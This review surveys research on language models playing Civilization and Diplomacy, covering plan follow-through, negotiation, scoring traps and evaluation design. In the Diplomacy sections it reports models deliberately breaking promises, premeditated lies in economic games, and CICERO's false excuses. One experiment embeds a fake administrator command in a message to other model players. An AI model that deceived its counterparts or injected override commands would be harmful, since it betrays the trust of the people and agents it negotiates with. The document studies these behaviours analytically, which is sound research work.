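In a third case Wilkinson mentions, a model playing India built a dominant scientific economy while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The model had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them.

These stories show what can go wrong, but Wilkinson presumably chose them because they are striking, so they can't show how common such failures are.

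### Could the models have done better?

Andrews and colleagues interpret both patterns as "deviations under instruction rather than absences of capability". The models had the tools, could call them and had received advice to do so. The researchers are right that the results don't show a general lack of strategic ability. But a model that can make a call may still be unable to recall it at the right moment, hundreds of turns later, with thousands of other calls in between.

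Psychologists call this kind of remembering prospective memory, and *TriggerBench* (2026) tests language models on it directly. In the test, GPT-4o received an instruction early in a conversation and later reached a point where it applied. When asked about the instruction, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even after 100,000 tokens of text. Without being asked, it acted on the instruction over 90% of the time in short conversations but under 40% of the time in the longest ones.

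*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that had to follow a formatting instruction while solving a maths problem. Compliance fell most when the instruction called for something at the end of the reply, such as a set closing phrase. For these instructions, it fell by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 in each of the two other models. Making the instructions more prominent raised compliance by 13 to 21 points when the model also had a long text to deal with.

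If the same thing happened in Civilization, the models' failure to check was partly a real limitation, though one that better software could reduce. GPT-4o is much older than the models in CivBench-VI, so its results can't settle the question. *PRO-LONG* (2026) provides better evidence because it includes Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that played Civilization. It gave three models a fuller record of their own past actions that they could search with code. This raised their scores by 15.7 to 21 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The models themselves were unchanged, so the gain came from how the harness handled memory.

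The playbook also gave advice rather than orders, because Andrews and colleagues softened it to allow more natural play. That makes it harder to say that a model that checked every 40 turns was disobeying. The model may have judged that a check was not worth the time. The paper does not establish that extra monitoring would have improved results, so this judgement has not been shown to be wrong.

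No human or scripted player has used the same interface, either. A short script could request the victory report every 20 turns and still play badly, while a person restricted to text might forget the checks as often as the models did. A follow-through score of 58% is also hard to call poor without knowing what share of their own written plans good human players carry out. Andrews and colleagues suggest testing software that makes the checks on a fixed schedule or keeps track of the model's commitments. If models won more games with that help, it would be much stronger evidence that poor attention had been holding them back.

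### When dropping a plan is sensible

A plan to found a city near the coast becomes a bad one if an enemy army lands there, but RAG@10 counts abandoning it as a failure, just as if the model had forgotten it. The model also writes a new plan in its diary every turn, so by the tenth turn it has had many chances to replace the original with something better. Because the playbook requires these plans, some may do little more than fill in the field.

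Research on other tasks suggests that some departures from a plan are mistakes caused by forgetting, and that a simple reminder helps. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by language models to repair software. The standard instructions included a plan: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix it, and test the fix. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models, and repeating it every five steps raised success rates.

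Other departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems, where the description of the fault gave enough information, and kept to the plan more on hard ones. As a result, it followed the plan slightly more closely in failed attempts than in successful ones, although that difference could be chance. In some cases, a model succeeded only without the plan, because when told to write a reproduction test, it wrote a wrong one and kept trying to pass it. A plan missing an important step led to worse results than no plan.

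Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that the models had made themselves, which are closer to a Civilization diary. Three models planned and then carried out tasks in four sets of tests covering websites, programming and a simulated household. The models completed every step of their plans in order in only 12% to 45% of attempts on three of the sets, depending on the model and the test, and in 42% to 68% on the fourth.

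In the household tasks, Gemma 4 kept to about half of its plans with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable when every step must be carried out, but Gemma's is much steeper than a fixed chance of success at each step would produce. A model with an 85% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time.

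Oota and colleagues also used software that made the models keep to the structure of their plans. Success rose from 48% to 92% in the household tasks and from 36% to 44% in the programming tasks. This is the best evidence that many of the plans the models had departed from were worth following. But the method that worked best in the household tasks carried out several plans separately and chose the most promising result, so part of the gain there may come from having more attempts.

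How far ahead to plan is a separate question. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared models that committed to long plans, based on guesses about what they could not yet see, with models that planned only for what they had observed. The two were about equally accurate, but the long plans failed more often and saved effort only when the guesses were well founded. A Civilization player who has explored a third of the map is in a similar position, and often has good reason to plan a few turns ahead and then replan.

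CivBench-VI's logs can help distinguish a sensible change of plan from a forgotten plan. If an enemy appeared on the coast at turn 92 and the model cancelled its planned city at turn 93, it was probably replanning. If nothing relevant changed and the city never appeared in the logs again, the model probably forgot.

### The gap between knowing and doing

The idea that a model may know what to do but not do it predates CivBench-VI. *BALROG* (2024), from Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, tested models on six games. GPT-4o did best at the time, with 32% of the possible score, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. In NetHack, GPT-4o sometimes died from eating rotten food, though when asked, it said this was very dangerous. The researchers called this a knowing-doing gap.

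BALROG found that every model it tested was far from solving NetHack. GPT-6 Astra has since won the game, so that result no longer describes the best models, but several studies from 2026 find the same kind of gap, mostly in smaller models. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), an agent had to place walls to keep a cat from reaching the edge of a board. Its notes already contained the right principle, to seal the shared exits early, but in play the agent waited until the cat was nearly at the edge.

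*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines the internal activity of three open language models as they played simple games of hidden information, including a form of poker. The researchers trained small statistical models to read facts such as an opponent's likely strategy from that activity. Acting optimally on those readings would have raised the language model's payoff in about 95% of games. However, the statistical models were trained on the correct answers, so they may have extracted information that the language model never used. When the researchers wrote the readings into the prompt, the language models did not consistently earn more.

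In most cases, the internal readings were also more accurate than what the models said when asked. A test that relies on a diary may therefore give a poor picture of the information the model has available.

Reasoning before acting seems to help models act on what they know. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on finding a key and opening a door on a grid. In a few failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. Across 3,194 decisions, the estimated loss from acting against its own information was about 43% lower when the model reasoned first than when it had to answer at once. Training can help too. In *PaperGuide* (2026), a small model chose the best of three options only 41.6% of the time after correctly identifying it, compared with 50.3% for a version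 trained to read research papers.

These failures may have more than one cause. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) finds that the gap between reading a situation correctly and acting well on it was the main source of error for every strong system on its benchmark. Models sometimes failed to combine facts they had read correctly, sometimes got distracted by an irrelevant detail, and sometimes chose the wrong next goal. For one system that read the situation almost perfectly, stating the next goal improved results by 16 points, while giving it more facts could not produce the same gain.

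The failures in Civilization seem just as varied. Korea lacked a fact it could have looked up, so a harness that reported every player's scientific output each turn might have corrected its mistake. Portugal, at least by the end, struggled to decide which threat mattered most, and a longer report might have made that harder.

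## What does Diplomacy show about negotiation, alliances and deception?

Programs can beat experienced people at Diplomacy, and general-purpose language models can play it without special training, bargaining, forming alliances and misleading one another. Meta's CICERO, the program researchers have studied most closely, seems to have won more through tactics than persuasion. Language models break many of the promises they make in the game, but often for reasons other than a plan to deceive.

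### Why players need each other

Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. A player takes over a supply centre by having a unit there at the end of autumn, and keeps it until another player does the same. A player can keep one army or fleet for each centre, so gaining a centre allows the player to build a unit, and losing one may force the player to disband a unit. Players can build only in their original home centres, and only if those are empty and still under their control. An attack on a supporting unit usually cancels its support. A player wins outright with 18 centres, but the surviving players can also agree to a draw. Many online games stop at a fixed date and score players by the centres they hold.

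A single unit can't dislodge another single unit, and all the powers start out nearly equal, so a player without allies rarely gets far. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) discusses a typical bargain, in which England offers to support a German fleet's move into Sweden. Suppose it is autumn and a Russian fleet holds Sweden. Germany's fleet is in the Skagerrak, the sea next to Sweden. Germany also owns the centre in Denmark but has left it unguarded. England has a fleet in Norway that could support the attack, and another in the North Sea that could reach Denmark. Germany can attack Sweden or bring its fleet back to Denmark.

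| Change in Germany's centres | England gives the support | England gives no support and attacks Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks Sweden | +1 | −1 |
| Germany returns to Denmark | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that England keeps its promise, attacking gains Germany p − (1 − p) centres on average, which is positive when p is above one half. To estimate p, Germany has to consider what England wants. England would gain Denmark immediately by breaking the promise, but having Germany as an ally against Russia could be worth more over the next few years.

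England's third option is to support Germany into Sweden with its fleet in Norway while its other fleet takes Denmark. England would then have kept the literal terms of its promise but still deceived its partner, so counting broken promises misses some deception.

### How CICERO played

Until 2022, most of the famous game-playing programs had mastered games such as chess, Go and poker, where talking to the opponent doesn't help. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced CICERO, which plays full-press Diplomacy. It combines a language model that writes messages with a separate planning program that chooses the moves.

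The planner predicts what every player will do, given the board and the conversations so far. It assumes that people want to do well but also tend to play as people usually do, and it scores each player's possible strategies accordingly:

value of a strategy = expected result − λ × distance from usual human play

The distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A large λ makes the planner predict that a player will act like a typical person in that position, while a small λ makes it predict that the player will pursue the best result. CICERO used a smaller λ for choosing its own moves than for predicting other players' moves, so it could depart from human habits when they led to worse results.

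Messages affect CICERO's plan by changing its prediction of what a typical person would do next. In one example, CICERO plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees to withdraw from the English Channel, CICERO estimates an 85% chance that England will do so and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place.

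The planner then gives the language model an "intent", which is a set of moves for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. The language model, trained on messages from 40,408 online games between people, writes a message that fits this intent. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would give away damaging information.

Bakhtin and colleagues entered CICERO in 40 games of an online league without telling the other players they faced a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, which may have helped CICERO because people had little time to question its odd messages.

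Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as largely honest, because its messages had to match its plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it, says in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that when CICERO planned to turn on someone, its language model wrote candidate messages that were honest about the attack. The filters rejected them all as harmful to the plan, so CICERO sent nothing. On the next turn it often apologised with a false excuse, such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", which Zijlstra thinks it had picked up from people who used it after a silence. Players often forgave CICERO and kept cooperating, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly.

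Nobody designed CICERO to deceive in this way. The honesty rule covered its plans for the coming turn but not its statements about the past, and the filter that protected its secrets caused the silences that CICERO made excuses for.

A player can also deceive without words. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy that forbids messages. In one game against Zijlstra, who was playing Austria, it moved into one of his home centres and then repeatedly supported his units where they stood, which had no tactical purpose except to signal friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked.

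### Tactics or persuasion?

CICERO could earn a high score by persuading other players or simply by moving its units well, and the score alone doesn't show which it did. To separate the two, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games between people and copies of CICERO. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the orders they intended to give. If a player later switched to an order that someone else had suggested, the study counted the switch as successful persuasion.

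CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. CICERO also averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers. It averaged 7.9 centres to people's 1.0 as Austria, but only 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

Human players succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while CICERO succeeded in only 10.9%. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO relies on strategy and has not mastered communication.

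This comparison isn't quite fair to CICERO, because the players knew that at least one opponent was a program and became good at spotting it. They may have ignored suggestions from a bot that they would have accepted from a person. They certainly treated it differently. By their own account, they lied in 273 of their 5,151 messages to CICERO, or 5.3%, and in 45 of 2,276 messages to one another, or 2%. They also suspected twice as many of CICERO's messages of being lies as they did of other people's, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments. (About half of the broken commitments that the researchers' software flagged were false alarms, so the second part is uncertain.)

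In a further experiment without human players, copies of CICERO played 180 games in which only three of the seven could send messages. Sending meaningful messages gained a copy at most 0.2 centres more than sending random ones from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 centres. This is good evidence that CICERO didn't need language to do well against itself, but weaker evidence about games with people, whose moves are harder to predict from the board alone.

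### Language models without special training

CICERO needed a purpose-built planner and a large collection of human games. The harness from Duffy and colleagues, published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, lets an ordinary language model choose the moves and write the messages. In the main comparison, the model under test always played France, and Devstral-Small, a fairly small model from the French company Mistral, played the other six powers. Each model played 20 games, which ended by 1925 on the game's calendar.

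A model's score is the number of years it survived plus the centres it held at the end, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, and the small Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. Surviving to 1925 is worth 25 points, so the models differ mostly in the remaining 4 to 16 points. The scores correlate fairly well (0.65) with a ranking based on people's votes for chatbot answers. Generally capable models therefore tend to do better, but the score combines how well they move units with how well they deal with the other models.

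Duffy and colleagues separated the two by having o3 and Kimi-K2 play again without messages. o3's lead grew from 0.65 points, which is well within chance, to 3.1. With messages, o3 had kept unusually good relations with the other powers even as its army grew. The researchers suspect that this held it back, because it tended not to take territory from allies. If so, o3's skill at maintaining good relations earned it few points.

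*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in older models. In games with four language-model players, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 centres without negotiation and 10 with it. GPT-4o went from 15 to 17, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from none to five. Yet o1 was the most persuasive negotiator. Other players accepted 67% of its proposals, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra conversation disrupted o1's reasoning. Their figures suggest an at least partly different explanation, because o1's success rate rose with negotiation, from 70% to 85% for all moves and from 44% to 83% for attacks. o1 also sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, far more than any other model. It may have planned well but attacked less often because it had made peace. They report only one total per setup, with no margin of error, so some of the drop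 in o1's total could be due to chance.

### Replaying a single decision

Full games are an inefficient way to study negotiation because hundreds of later moves can obscure the effect of a small change in a message. Duffy and colleagues' Critical State Analysis instead loads one saved position and replays a single phase 30 to 120 times while varying one thing, such as the wording of the prompt. This uses about one-eightieth of the text needed for the same number of full games, but it can't show whether a tactic that works in that phase ruins an alliance three game years later.

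They used the method to study persuasion. In the saved position, every other power labeled Turkey an "enemy". The model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve its standing, using an approach the researchers assigned: reason, a sincere apology, lies, or an appeal to empathy or fairness. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if the other player changed its label for Turkey to anything better.

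Apologies and lies worked much better than the other three methods, though lies still succeeded only 11% of the time. A sixth method, in which Turkey's message included a fake administrator's command to obey, succeeded in 31% of attempts but would be useless against a human diplomat. For every method, the test measured a change of label, not whether the other powers stopped attacking.

The second experiment was about aggression. Under the original instructions, weaker models often ordered their units to hold their positions, which gains no territory. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the instructions three times in increasingly forceful language, and the last version included lines such as "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". Hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1% of Mistral-Small's total. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten, up from three. The model was the same,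 so its poor results under the original instructions were weak evidence that it couldn't plan a conquest.

### Broken promises and lies

Duffy and colleagues also checked how often four models kept their word. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and another judged whether the next set of orders honoured them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The type of promise mattered more than the model:

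| Model | Promises to stay neutral broken | Promises of support broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 71.8% |

The researchers call these betrayals and interpret them as an emerging sense of strategic cost, with models keeping the promises that restrict them least. The pattern may also reflect how hard each promise is to carry out. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correctly written order that names another player's unit and its destination. The harness lists a model's possible moves, but the model has to work out its possible supports for other powers itself. Models also got support orders wrong more often than any other kind. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so they could record a betrayal when a model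 had tried to help and made a mistake, or had forgotten to act.

The Civilization VI records from the previous section give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Models had nobody to deceive in that game, but they still fell about 42% short of carrying out the plans in their own diaries within ten turns, which is within the 35% to 51% range for broken promises in Diplomacy.

Some of the betrayals were clearly deliberate. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway about a year and a half later in the game, and Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the move into Rome was preparation for further expansion. In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. It soon lost the rest of its territory, and while losing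 it passed its conqueror intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues think Kimi-K2 may adapt to the strength of its opponent, but two games could also differ for many other reasons.

To call a broken promise a lie, a researcher needs to know what the player intended when making it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, built this into their experiment. They used six simple economic games instead of Diplomacy. In each round, five language models wrote private plans, announced in turn what they would do, and then acted. Broken promises fall into two groups, depending on whether the announcement already contradicted the private plan:

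premeditation rate = broken promises that contradicted the plan / all broken promises

One of the games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally. If all order cheap meals, each earns 3 points. If only one orders an expensive meal, that diner earns 6.8 and the others earn 1.8 each. If all order expensive meals, each earns 2. A diner always earns more by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order, but benefits if the others believe the cheap meal earns more.

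In groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2, the models broke 96.7% of their promises in this game, and almost all of these breaches were already in their private plans. But GPT-5.2 broke only 15.3% of its promises in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that second game, but 61.9% in another where one player has to give up some of its own reward for the whole group. The rates vary so much between games that a single rate of dishonesty for either model would mean very little.

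Broken promises were sometimes harmless. Llama-4-Maverick broke 98.4% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma by saying it would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Groups of five Llamas earned 2.99 points each, close to the most that all five could earn at once.

The models also wrote these private plans on request, and Shi and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how a model reached its decision. Still, a plan to "announce cheap, order expensive" is much better evidence of intent than a missing support order.

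### How far the instructions produce the betrayals

The most vivid stories come from the games that Every streamed in 2025, in which 18 models took turns playing the great powers. Every ran dozens of games, some as long as 36 hours, according to a copy of its newsletter on ElevenReader. In one threat to a rival, DeepSeek's R1 wrote, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight". In their launch note, the makers described o3 as a master manipulator that won by lying to and betraying other players, and reported that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing.

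Stories picked from dozens of games can't show how often a model lied, but a measurement by Duffy and colleagues is consistent with the story about Claude. Most models increasingly labelled the other players as enemies as they gained territory, with Claude 4 Opus the exception.

Every's builder called R1's aggression unprompted. But even the basic instructions in the harness that Duffy and colleagues published tell a model to achieve "world domination" and to "expand aggressively", and the prompt for choosing orders adds, "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do." If the public games used similar wording, nobody asked R1 to make that particular threat, but the threat was unsurprising given the task.

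Shi and colleagues also prompt the models in a way that encourages deception. They tell each model to maximise its own outcome and ask separately what it will do and what it will say in public, which comes close to suggesting that the two could differ. Yet with the same prompts, the models were completely honest in some games, so the wording alone can't explain the lies. The rewards in each game must have mattered a great deal.

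Models also bluff with much plainer instructions. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player war game whose prompt contains little beyond the rules. Of the messages that losing players sent late in the game, 28% contained threats they had no means of carrying out. Players announced 14% of the silos they built, compared with 41% of their tank production. This looks like concealment, although the omissions may have been accidental. Evidently, a model playing to win can bluff without being told to.

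Diplomacy gives players a reason to break promises. Only one player can reach the 18 supply centres needed to win outright, so any alliance between players who want to do so has to end, and the rules don't penalise a broken promise. Changing the rules can remove the problem. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a 2022 study, describes Diplomacy programs that agree on joint plans through binding contracts, which a partner can't back out of after signing.

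A convincing test of how much the victory condition matters would keep the models, the map and the messaging the same but reward a shared draw as much as a win. If the models then almost stopped lying, their earlier lying would be a response to the goal, but if they continued, there would be more reason to worry about the models themselves. Duffy and colleagues varied their prompts to study tactics, and did not compare how often models kept their promises under different goals.

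Deception in these games shows that a model can mislead another player when that serves its goal, even without being trained to do so. This matters for any system that might negotiate on someone's behalf. But it doesn't show that the model would lie to the person it works for, because everyone playing Diplomacy has agreed to a game in which lying is allowed. Similarly, Claude 4 Opus's loyalty to its allies doesn't prove that it would be honest elsewhere, and never abandoning a bad partner could be a fault in a real negotiation.

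A model's behavior in one game doesn't reliably predict its behavior even in another game. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, recounts an earlier experiment with nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. OpenAI's models were so cooperative in that experiment that they did badly against hostile opponents, but an OpenAI model was the most deceptive player in Every's Diplomacy games.

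None of the Diplomacy experiments described here included a model from 2026, and newer models are probably better at this kind of play. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026) covers many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret evil team has to mislead the other players. Patel found that current models could carry out inventive joint schemes and reason together to expose them, though he saw limits in their long-term strategy. Because the evil team has to deceive, the matches test how well models lie but give little evidence of how inclined they are to do so.

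### Playing against copies

Nearly all the language-model results come from games against other language models, often several copies of the same one. When the opponents are copies, they all share the same weaknesses. Six copies of Devstral-Small may all accept the same false offer, whereas a group of six people would probably include someone who had seen it before. Turkey's success with apologies and fake commands came against Mistral-Small, and the result might have reversed with a different model in the other seats.

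In Shi and colleagues' mixed groups, a model's score depended heavily on the other players. Llama did very well in the Diner's Dilemma among copies of itself, but it averaged 0.02 points when it played with four copies of Claude, which averaged 2.62. When the Claude copies announced that they would order cheap meals, Llama tended to order one too, and the Claude copies then ordered expensive ones. Llama did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's announcements.

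GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction. When playing with copies of itself, it kept making false promises for all ten rounds. In groups with Claude, both models lied at first but were announcing their orders truthfully by the fourth round. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still did not cooperate. Both ordered the expensive meal every time and earned no more than before.

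A program's results against copies of itself can also be a poor guide to how well it plays with people. Before CICERO, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program to play Diplomacy without messages by having it play against itself. It was better than any human in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned habits that potential human allies didn't share. This is why CICERO's planner stays close to human play.

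People also learn about their opponents between games. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' study, players who had met CICERO before were better at recognising it than newcomers. A language model opponent with no memory of earlier games can believe the same excuse every time, so testing how well a model keeps people's trust requires human opponents who play it more than once.

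## How much of a result comes from the model, and how much from scoring, software or luck?

No experiment cleanly separates the effects of the model, scoring, software and luck, but several show how large each can be. In CivBench-V, a change in the software reversed the order of two models. In CivBench-VI, luck could easily explain why some models won games and others didn't. The on-screen score can also favour the wrong player, particularly early in a game.

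### When the player in front is really behind

Suppose two players of a Civilization-style game have reached turn 40. One has three large cities, while the other has just used up many of its citizens to send out settlers. The first has the higher score, but the second may be well ahead by turn 120. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) call a pair of game positions a scoreboard trap when the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome. They studied traps mainly in Freeciv, whose score counts citizens, technologies, wonders and culture. Under the rules they used most, each group of settlers takes two citizens from a city, so expanding can immediately lower a player's score.

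To find out where a position leads, Liu and colleagues save it and have Freeciv's built-in AI play it to the end eight times, with different chance events each time. They then average the player's eight final scores. Positions A and B form a trap if both of these are true:

current score of A > current score of B

average final score of A < average final score of B

A small gap between two averages could be due to chance, so the researchers use only pairs whose gap is more than twice its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary if they repeated the replays. Suppose A scores 30 now and averages 41 at the end, while B scores 22 now and averages 53. The final gap is 12, so the pair counts as a trap if the standard error is 5, but they leave it out if the standard error is 7.

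In 40 Freeciv games of 120 turns each, 26% of nearly 58,000 usable pairs were traps. The researchers ran similar tests on seven other games:

| Game | Score on display | Share of pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces left on the board | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
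| Freeciv | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go, on a small board | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In the middle of an Othello game, the score is usually a worse guide to the winner than a coin toss. It is usually better to bet on the player with fewer discs, because a player with many discs often has few good moves left.

The rates depend on who plays the positions to the end. Liu and colleagues used deliberately weak programs for several of the games, and the players in the Hearts replays chose cards at random. A strong player might keep a lead that a weak one would lose. In Freeciv, the outcome is a score rather than a victory, so the replays test whether an early score predicts a later one, but not whether the later score shows who is winning.

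In Freeciv, traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the game, 29% just before the halfway point and 8% in the last tenth. An evaluator who stopped every game early to save money and compared scores could therefore easily rank the models in the wrong order.

Liu and colleagues also report that the current score predicted the final score less well as games got longer. The correlation between the two fell from 0.81 in 60-turn games to 0.12 in 80-turn games, while the trap rate rose from 30% to 54%. This evidence is weak because they played only ten games of each length. Their 120-turn games had a trap rate of 26%, so length can't be the whole explanation.

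Most of these comparisons pair positions from different games, and some players start on better land. So the researchers also compared games that began from the same saved position, with the same map and opponents, so that the player's own decisions made the difference. Traps made up 18% to 23% of these pairs up to turn 69, and 7% to 10% after that. This shows that a player's choices can raise its score now and leave it worse off later. It is the most relevant result for comparing models, because a fair test would also give them the same start.

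### Models mostly follow the score

Language models rarely recognise these traps. Liu and colleagues described pairs of Freeciv positions to six models, including GPT-6 Astra, and asked which position would lead to the better outcome. Each description gave every player's score, plus the gold, technologies, cities and units of the player in question. The models were right on 77% to 82% of ordinary pairs but only 26% to 34% of traps, where guessing would get 50%. Astra did best on the traps. When the prompt warned that visible scores can mislead, the five leading models still got only 32% to 38% of the traps right.

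The test used equal numbers of traps and ordinary pairs. If 26% of pairs were traps, as in the 40 Freeciv games, Astra would be right about 69% of the time (0.26 × 34% + 0.74 × 82%). Always choosing the higher score would be right 74% of the time. The models considered more than the score, but on balance this made their judgements slightly worse.

The descriptions contained enough information to do much better. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs labelled with the outcomes of replays and other finished games. It then judged 77.5% of new traps and 88% of ordinary pairs correctly. With every score hidden, it still got 69% of the traps right. A version trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments instead of real outcomes got only 39%, so it seems to have learned most of Sol's mistakes.

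Some of the trained judge's skill was specific to the rules used in its training. Its accuracy on traps fell to 59% under another set of Freeciv rules, while Astra, which had no training for either set, scored 49%.

Misjudging pairs of positions does not necessarily ruin a model's play. Liu and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, to play Freeciv with different rewards. When they trained it on the last 80 turns, rewarding the current score raised its final score by 0.8 points, while using the trained judge's reward raised it by 8.9. But when they extended training to whole games, the model rewarded for its current score averaged 23.3 points, compared with 23.4 for the best alternative.

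### Estimating who is winning

Another problem with Civilization V's score is that it favours conquest. A player who captures cities also gains people and land, all of which count towards the score, but a player can complete a spaceship or win a diplomatic vote with a much smaller empire. Chen and colleagues found that the score predicted winners reasonably well in games that ended in military domination, but poorly in the others.

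They replaced it with a turn-by-turn estimate of each player's chance of winning. They built the estimator from 551 games: the 307 with language models, the 50 with null agents and 194 that the built-in AI played against itself. The estimator receives 23 facts about each player, such as its technologies, votes, gold income and military strength, along with how much of the game has passed. It learns from the finished games which combinations of these tend to come before a win. The version they chose compares all eight players with one another, and its estimates add up to 100%.

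Chen and colleagues then average each player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight. In a simplified game with three estimates, a player might have a 10% chance a quarter of the way through, 20% at halfway and 60% at the end:

(0.25 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% + 1 × 60%) / (0.25 + 0.5 + 1) = 41%

An ordinary average would be 30%. The researchers then made two corrections to the result before using it to calculate the Elo ratings. In 146 of the 551 games, the winner was not the strongest player by this measure, for example because it won a surprise science victory, so they adjusted its standing to reflect the win. They also adjusted for the civilization each player received, because some are stronger than others and the random draw distributed them unevenly. Without the second correction, some setups would move up or down by two or three places.

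This method draws far more information from a game than a single win or loss provides. But any error in the estimator passes into the ratings, so Chen and colleagues checked the estimator in three ways.

The first check, predictive validity, is whether the estimates match what happened in games the estimator had not seen. Given one random position from a winner and one from a loser, the chosen estimator gives the winner the higher chance of winning 86.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the in-game score alone. The improvement is modest overall and comes mainly from victories other than conquest.

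The construct validity check described earlier found that the estimator relied on growth, influence and score, but very little on current military strength or active wars, even in games won by conquest. The researchers suggest that the score already reflects military success and that a snapshot of one turn can't show how a war is going. If so, the ratings may undervalue a player who is preparing a successful campaign but has not yet captured anything.

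To test convergent validity, the ratings were recalculated with each of seven estimators, including one based only on the score. The average correlation between the resulting ratings was 0.925, which suggests that the choice of estimator matters little. But all seven estimators were fitted to the same games, and most used the same facts about each player, so they could easily share the same errors. Psychologists would usually also want the rating to agree with a different measure of the same ability, such as expert players' opinions of the model's decisions.

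All three checks therefore test agreement within the game. Even perfect results would be no evidence of how a model would handle a real budget crisis or border dispute. The estimator also estimates the strength of a position regardless of who created it, and in CivBench-V the built-in AI handled much of the play.

### The same model with different briefings

In the version of CivBench-V with briefings, GPT-OSS-120B summarizes the reports on cities, military forces and recent events in separate briefings on military, economic and diplomatic affairs. The main model can set the focus of each briefing, but the briefings may not include recommendations or speculation. Chen and colleagues used this weaker model for all the briefings to imitate a system built on a limited budget.

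| Model | Rating without briefings | Rating with briefings | Change | Tokens the main model read per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 | 13.4 million → 7.4 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 | 13.8 million → 7.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 | 12.4 million → 5.3 million |

These changes are large enough to reverse which model looks like the better strategist. Without briefings, Sonnet 4.5 is 61 points ahead of Kimi K2.5 and should rank above it in about 59% of games. With briefings, Kimi is 105 points ahead and should rank above Sonnet in about 65%.

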